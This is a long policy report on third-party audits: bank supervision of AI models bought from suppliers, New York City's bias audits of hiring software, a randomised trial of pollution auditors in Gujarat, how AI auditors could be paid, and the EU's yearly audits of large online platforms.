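Federal supervisors have made it harder for examiners to criticise a bank over its documentation. On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that require a bank to fix a problem. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. Sparse documentation of a complaints model might no longer justify a notice, since misplaced complaints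 rarely threaten a bank's finances. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies in October to drop the new limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

American bank examiners' findings are confidential, so there is little public evidence of how well banks check the models they buy. The best British evidence is a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. In it, 46% of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The firms attributed their partial understanding mostly to models from outside suppliers.

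### Audit rights and pooled audits

A bank that wants to know more can ask for a right to audit the supplier, and has to get it into the contract before signing. The 2023 American guidance on suppliers recommends considering such a clause but does not require one. Under the guidance, banks that lack the bargaining power to get one should work out what risk remains and whether they can accept it.

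The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires audit rights for some of the technology services that banks, insurers and other financial firms use. If a service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank and the supplier may agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect the supplier's other customers. But the bank first decides whether the function is critical or important. It could reasonably conclude that sorting complaints is not, in which case the contract does not have to include these audit rights.

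Audit rights are also expensive to use. A small bank can't send a team of machine-learning specialists to a supplier, and a supplier with thousands of customers doesn't want a separate audit from each one. EU rules therefore let customers pool their audits, sharing the cost and the findings. In 2020, for example, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European banks and insurers, audited Google's cloud business. A group like this can hire better auditors than most of its members could alone, and a supplier will find it harder to turn away, but any mistake the auditors make affects all the members.

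Banks often settle for reports from an auditor hired by the supplier. For critical or important functions, EU rules do not let a bank rely on these reports alone over time. Most of the reports cover security and continuity of service, so the bank would still have to check for itself whether the model can recognise a complaint about discrimination.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a bank that buys complaints software from a small firm may have no agreement with the large developer whose model the software is built on. Banks do not know how far down this chain their duty extends. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) records a request for clear limits and a complaint that examiners apply the 2023 guidance inconsistently.

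### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

DORA also lets EU authorities examine the most important suppliers directly. Every financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many firms depend on a supplier, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it. In a 2024 trial, only 6.5% of nearly 950 registers passed every data check, although many of the others had just a few errors.

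The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. For each supplier, one of the three authorities leads the oversight and can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, that authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Suppliers pay fees for their oversight but do not choose the overseer.

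The overseer's conclusions are only recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. If it refuses, the authorities can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, which would be a drastic step when hundreds of banks depend on the supplier. The oversight also concentrates on security, resilience and the supplier's handling of risk, so an overseer could be satisfied with Google's data centres without assessing how a Google model sorts complaints.

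American regulators have had a comparable power for decades. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself.

### How far a regulator can rely on the buyer

A bank has some advantages over the supplier and an outside laboratory. It can see how the model performs on real work over time, and it does not depend on the supplier for fees. It also loses money if the model fails at certain jobs. For example, when a fraud detector misses stolen cards, the bank often has to refund the customers, so it has good reason to test the detector thoroughly and replace it if it does badly.

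That incentive is weaker for complaints. When the model puts an allegation of discrimination in the slow pile, the customer suffers first, and the bank may save money if she gives up. The bank loses money later, if at all, through a fine or a lawsuit. It has still less reason to look for harm to people who are not its customers. For example, it would gain little from finding out whether the same general-purpose model helps criminals break into other companies' computers. A regulator can therefore put more trust in a bank's tests when the bank itself pays for the errors, and should check other uses more closely.

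The number of banks that have approved a model can also overstate the evidence for it. If 40 banks buy the same model, their supervisor may hold 40 favourable files. Each bank's tests on its own data are separate evidence, but the sections on training data and security may all rely on the same few supplier documents, so any error in those documents could appear in all 40 files. This overlap is probably growing. In the British survey, the three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% two years earlier.

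Only the supervisor, however, can read all 40 files. A bank that sees its model miss more complaints in March may attribute the rise to its own customers. If a dozen banks report the same rise that month, a change by the supplier is the more likely cause, and the supervisor can ask the supplier about it or warn the other banks.

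## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

An employer in New York City that lets software choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results online. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The audits are third-party assurance, but the city department that enforces the law does not receive them and has no list of the employers that need them. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can collect every bank's file on a model.

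### Which tools and employers the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an "automated employment decision tool" as software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law covers such a tool if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

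The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its rules. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

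Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 50% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 30% and references 20%. The second doesn't need one because it gives the score and the interview 40% each and never lets the score overrule a recruiter. A rejected applicant has no way to tell whether the employer needed an audit.

The law covers every stage of hiring, including the first screening, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers. It does not cover software that searches for people to invite to apply. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to such an office. The law also covers employment agencies in the city.

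The employer is responsible for the audit, but most employers lease their hiring software from a vendor, which may commission an audit for its customers to use. Whoever commissions the audit chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has made auditors too lenient in other industries. The city doesn't approve or register auditors, and only rules out anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest.

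### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. If the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women, the rates are 30% and 20%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 20% / 30%, or 0.67. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

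American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. To satisfy this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule", the tool would have had to select 36 women instead of 30. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, can post the result and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The employer may still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination in hiring. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not enforce those laws, and it passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

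The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. A small employer whose tool selects 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women also gets 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.89. With the larger numbers, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. The department does not require statistical significance and leaves the matter to the auditor.

Tools that give scores need a different calculation, because the auditor may not know what score an applicant needed to get through. The rules use the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The employer would post an impact ratio of 1, even if it interviewed only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them were men. The interview rates would then be 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

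### Age, disability and whether the tool works

The auditor does not have to check whether the people a tool selects do the job well. Given enough applicants, a program that picked them at random would have impact ratios close to 1, even though it would not help the employer find good workers.

The ratio also does not show the cause of a disparity. A ratio of 0.67 could arise because the vendor trained the program on a company's past hires, most of them men, and the program learned to favour men. It could also arise because the job requires a licence that fewer of the women held. An investigator would have to examine the program and the job to distinguish between these causes.

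The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A bias audit of that software under Local Law 144 could have met every requirement without mentioning age. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

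### Whose applicants the auditor counts

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that Local Law 144 and its rules do not settle how an auditor should get access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Usually, neither the employer nor its auditor sees the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the model. An auditor can still calculate an impact ratio, which requires only a table of applicants and results, but even that table can mislead.

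An audit normally uses "historical data", meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. Several employers may pool their records, and each contributor can rely on the joint result. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At each of nine employers, the tool selects 40 men and 40 women. The tenth uses the tool differently, and there it selects 40 men and 20 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5 at the tenth employer but 0.95 in the pooled data, and all ten employers can post the pooled figure.

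If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no standards. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About one in six reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result could not show how the tool treated people.

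Missing answers are a more common problem, because many applicants do not state their sex or race and the rules forbid auditors to guess. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of the audits. These gaps can change an audit's result substantially. In the earlier example, the tool selected 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women. Suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 30 out of 200, or 15%, and the ratio would fall to 0.5. If it selected all 50, the women's rate would be 40%, above the men's 30%.

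Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing answers. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing answers belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure was 28%.

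### Looking for the audits

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment pages of its website, or link to one there. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the numbers, rates and impact ratios for each group. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use such a tool, at least ten business days before doing so.

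Wright and colleagues tested how many employers published their audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers and searched for these documents from 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

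| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, these numbers are small for a city where many large employers use software to sort applicants.

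The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may be complying because they don't use such software, or give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may be in breach because they have never heard of the law, or because they commissioned an audit and hid the result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If only 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, all 14 may have complied, but if 200 did, only 7% had posted an audit.

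Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but nobody checks such claims. One employer said it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York to comply. That may be a real effect of the law, but it is hard to know whether the people who now read the CVs are any fairer than the software.

Employers also have a reason not to post a bad audit. The penalty for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. A posted impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have an impact ratio below 0.8 for some group. Yet only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the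 audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Selective posting would explain the difference, although the researchers could not prove it.

Some employers do post unfavourable results. In the later, larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%, which partly reconciles this figure with the earlier one.

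Published audits also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found employers and auditors replacing the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tool or skipped the audit.

### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had mostly waited for complaints and received very few.

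One reason was that many complaints never reached the department. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public phone line, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls did not get through to the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. Rejected applicants also seldom know that a program scored them.

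The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. If most of these are real, the department missed nearly all of them. It had a workbook for such reviews and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help, but used neither for these decisions.

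The department chose the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Every company in the sample had therefore at least tried to comply. The sample excluded employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing, so neither the department's review nor the state's can show how common such employers are.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It would have been surprising if it had, given how it looked.

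### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies repeat their audits each year, and interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department, citing a lack of resources, declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a way of finding offenders without complaints, or investigate all the potential violations the state had found.

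That excuse is weaker now. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine can also issue subpoenas. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power.

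New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. On 5 October 2026 the whole Council held a ten-hour hearing on the risks of AI, with 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Much of the attention went to more dramatic dangers than hiring software. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher warned of human extinction. A few days earlier, Levine had set out the city's strategy, which emphasized enforcing existing laws, including Local Law 144.

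The Council also had ten AI bills before it. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several would make companies meet standards that nobody has yet written. This objection is fair, and experience with test data under Local Law 144 supports it. The Chamber also opposed the package's bounties for whistleblowers. But a bounty might be worthwhile for hiring software, because a recruiter, unlike an outsider, knows how much weight her employer gives the software's score.

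Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices instead of audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. Employers therefore have some reason to run the tests, but they don't have to show them to anyone before a claim is made.

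### A list of who should have filed

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. People would no longer have to search for audits, and employers would find it harder to quietly replace a bad result. To identify employers that never had an audit, the regulator also needs a register of everyone who uses hiring software, including employers that believe the law does not cover them. Providers that claim an exemption under the EU's AI Act must still register, but in New York an employer can exempt itself without telling anyone.

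Wright and colleagues go further, suggesting that the law remove most of the employer's discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. More employers would then need audits, including some whose recruiters barely glance at the score, but an inspector could look at the software to decide whether a company was covered.

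Suppose a register listed 1,000 employers with software that scores applicants, of which 200 had filed an audit, 500 had claimed an exemption and 300 had filed nothing. The department could write to the 300 the same day and ask a random sample of the 500 how they use the score. At present, it can find only those of the 200 that have posted their audits, and it has to search for them.

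## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

New York employers and their software vendors choose and pay their own auditors, as most companies do when they need a third-party audit. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest distorts audits, and whether a regulator can correct it, comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator in which plants were randomly assigned to a reformed audit system or the old one (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

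### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits in 1996 because inspections alone had failed to make plants obey pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

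The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

Even so, the Board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The Board gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board did nothing with them.

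### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. From 2009, the reformed system applied to 233 of them, and the other 240 kept the old one.

Under the reformed system, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew that these checks might happen, but not where.

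In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

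### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for soot and dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors also reported some very clean plants as just under the limit, probably because inventing a figure was cheaper than measuring.

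The pattern was similar for other pollutants. The table combines all of them. Its last two rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming that no auditor reported a breach where there was none.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| False reports of compliance | 28.8% | 5.4% |
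| Detection rate | 35% | 86% |
| In breach among readings that pass | 34% | 8% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, about one in three passing readings was wrong.

Some auditors still lied, or at least were very inaccurate. Under the reformed system, they reported 39% of soot readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that band.

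Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from switching to better auditors.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference between the groups came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers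 capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to be penalised if an auditor reported truthfully. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator acted on them. New York's audit law sets no minimum impact ratio, so better auditors might not change much there.

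The reform also didn't get non-filing plants to submit audits. In the second year, 30% of plants in the reformed group and 36% of the others filed no audit. Some had closed or believed they were exempt, but the researchers suspect that, under the old system, especially dirty plants deliberately avoided filing.

### Which change did the work?

The researchers cannot say what effect each change had on its own, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

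When auditors in the reformed group began earning bonuses for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other group stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system were also more accurate when a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

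The parts of the reform probably depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent them. If the plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business even with some back-checks. If the regulator assigns auditors at random but the fee is 24,000 rupees, they can't afford to do the work. A regulator that copies only the random assignment should not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

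### When a false report pays

Suppose a false report gains the auditor *g*. The regulator back-checks the report with probability *p*, and an auditor caught lying loses *L*. The expected loss is *pL*, so the auditor expects to gain from lying when *g* is greater than *pL*. With a back-check rate of 20%, as in Gujarat, *L* has to be more than five times *g* to deter the lie.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost an honest auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant. An auditor who invents the readings without visiting the plant saves that much, so the penalty would have to exceed 130,000 rupees to deter this, nearly three times the trial's fee. A bribe or the hope of repeat business would raise *g* further.

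A penalty of 5*g* is enough to deter a single lie, but it may not deter repeated lying. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it lies about all of them, it gains 15*g*, and the chance that the regulator back-checks at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or 96%. Suppose a team that is caught pays a single penalty of 6*g*, however often it lied. Its expected loss is then about 5.8*g*, far less than its gain, even though a single lie would lose money on average. The regulator can prevent this by rechecking all the reports of any auditor it catches and penalising each false one. It can also take away the auditor's licence, if the licence is worth enough in future fees.

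### After the trial

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can pick one. The plant pays a fixed fee. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, reports that the new rules also provide for academic auditors to recheck the work.

India's national auditor later found problems with the scheme when it examined 26 reports from 2017 to 2019, most of them probably from much larger plants than those in the trial. CAG of India's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the Board's own inspections and online monitors. Some mismatches may be innocent, since emissions vary from day to day. But the Board had also failed to ask auditors about missing data. It lacked the staff to do so, because the state had cut its posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, even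 though the number of permits the Board had granted had more than tripled in twelve years.

Another Indian state, Odisha, also picks auditors at random and pays them itself. The regulator charges larger plants in its middle pollution category 25,000 rupees a year for the audits (Odisha State Pollution Control Board, 2017). Plants that submit an audit are exempt from routine inspections. This frees inspectors for other work but removes one way the regulator could discover that an auditor was lying.

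National rules followed in August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random but leaves their fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a company commissions itself. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This safeguard works only if an official has visited the plant, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the state boards' 11,562 posts were vacant.

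### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest does. AI developers usually choose their outside assessors, and an assessor may want to be invited back. But AI assessors can depend on a developer for more than money. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal to check whether companies understand research that AI has done for them, points out that an auditor may also rely on the company's voluntary access to models or data. <br>

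If a central fund paid auditors, they would no longer depend on the audited company for fees, but they would still depend on it for access. This is one reason *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also calls for outside oversight of the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information. A regulator that assigns an AI auditor would similarly have to give that auditor a right to see the model.

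A bigger difference is that pollution can be measured against a clear standard. A chimney has a legal limit in milligrams, and a college can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same gas with the same equipment. For advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit, and assessors often don't state what counts as a pass. A back-check can show whether an auditor ran the tests and reported the results correctly, but if two auditors disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, it cannot show that either of them lied.

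Even that is difficult, because a repeated test may give a different result. Small differences in set-up, timing or model version can change a score substantially, and developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation. Suppose a back-check contradicts 80% of false reports but also 20% of honest ones. A lying auditor then expects to lose 0.8*pL* and an honest one 0.2*pL*, so lying is worthwhile when *g* is greater than 0.6*pL*. With *p* at 20%, the penalty has to be more than 8.3 times *g* to deter lying, and few people would take the job if an honest auditor suffered that penalty after one back-check in five.

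The trial dealt with a milder version of this problem by basing auditors' pay on average differences over many readings, so that one odd result had little effect. An AI regulator could do the same. It could also require the developer to keep a copy of the model that the auditor tested, and the auditor to keep the questions and settings, so that a second team can run the test several times under the same conditions. Back-checks are easier for hiring software, because anyone with the auditor's table of applicants can recalculate the impact ratio and should get the same number.

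Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, and they offered to do more audits than the researchers needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess the most capable AI models. Many of these organisations have a speciality, such as deception or biological risks, so a draw from the whole list could assign specialists in biological risks to audit a company's cybersecurity. A regulator could hold a separate draw for each speciality, but a developer could easily guess the result if only two or three organisations were eligible. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they probably would at a large AI developer.

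One advantage of having few developers is that a regulator with ten audits a year can back-check part of every one. If the back-checks are reliable, *p* is then close to 1 and the penalty only has to exceed *g*. But *g* could be very large, because a developer may earn far more from releasing a model a month early than a textile plant saves by not treating its waste water.

### Other ways to pay AI auditors

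Organisations that assess advanced AI get most of their funding from philanthropy and from the developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress towards other arrangements by the end of the year. The alternatives they list are funding from insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors, an industry levy, or a mixture of these. They do not estimate the cost of any option, and they recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. The drawbacks in this table do not come from their paper.

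| Who pays | Possible advantage | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if an auditor understates a risk they cover | They have little reason to look for harm they do not cover |
| A regulator's fund | The regulator can choose the auditor and fix the fee | It may set the fee too low, or prefer results that make its own work look good |
| Business customers | They suffer if the product fails | Each may wait for another to pay, and they gain little from checks on harm to outsiders |
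| An industry levy | No developer can stop paying one particular auditor | The developers may control the body that spends the money |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have more reason than a developer to want an accurate answer. But some insurers have asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it. An insurer that does cover AI risks would still care mostly about losses up to its policy limit. If it covers $100 million and a disaster costs $10 billion, it bears 1% of the damage.

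The Indian schemes give some idea of what independent audits cost, at least for factories. The trial's fee was nearly twice what plants paid under the old system, mainly because it covered measurements that many auditors had been skipping. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost a total of $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant from cleaner air and water.

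AI audits cost much more than pollution audits, but AI developers are also much richer than the plants in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues believe that even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. If the leading developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, for example, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would still pay for their own audits, as plants in Gujarat do, but they could not choose a lenient auditor, bargain over the fee or withhold it after a bad report.

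A more modest reform would limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other professions often treat a client as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of advanced AI could stay below these levels, because there are so few developers. A firm with five equally large clients gets 20% of its income from each, so it would need other kinds of work or a higher limit.

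## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. These third-party audits cover algorithms, including the recommender systems that choose which videos, posts and products each user sees. The reports go to the regulator as well as the public, unlike those from New York's bias audits. Platforms had published two full rounds of reports by the end of 2025 and began publishing a third in November 2026.

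### Choosing an auditor

The yearly audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Google Search, Wikipedia and Pornhub. The European Commission supervises them.

Article 37 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the platform to pay for the audit. The platform also picks the auditor and must make sure that the auditor is independent and competent. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. The fee can't depend on the result. After ten consecutive years, the platform has to find a new auditor.

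These rules stop auditors from auditing their own consultancy work, but a platform can still drop an auditor who displeases it. The ten-year limit probably makes little difference, since plants in Gujarat had to change auditors every three years and their auditors still wrote false reports.

The platform must give the auditor access to its data, premises, computer systems and test environments, make staff available and answer questions. These access rules are much stronger than those in the AI Act, which give a notified body only a limited right to examine a trained model.

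### Reasonable assurance and the possible opinions

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each of the platform's duties with "reasonable assurance". This means high but not absolute confidence, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The regulation does not express this confidence as a percentage.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
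|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor criticises its benchmarks or recommends improvements |
| Negative | It did not comply |
| No conclusion | The auditor could not reach reasonable assurance and must explain why |

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that breaks one of its 80 duties therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks 40, so a regulator will learn more from the separate conclusions.

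Before testing, the auditor estimates three risks: that the platform breaks a rule, that the platform's own controls miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply such risks together. The weaker the controls, the more thorough the testing has to be to keep the overall risk the same. Suppose the chance of a breach is 40%, the controls miss half of all breaches, and the auditor misses a quarter of those. The chance of an undetected breach is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%. If the controls miss 90% of breaches instead, the auditor can miss only about 14% of those to keep the risk at 5%.

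Auditors always have to test the platform's controls, but they have to test an algorithm directly only if they have reasonable doubts or think the tests necessary. Auditors who find the paperwork convincing may therefore not have to run any direct tests. These tests can include simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

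### Does the off switch work?

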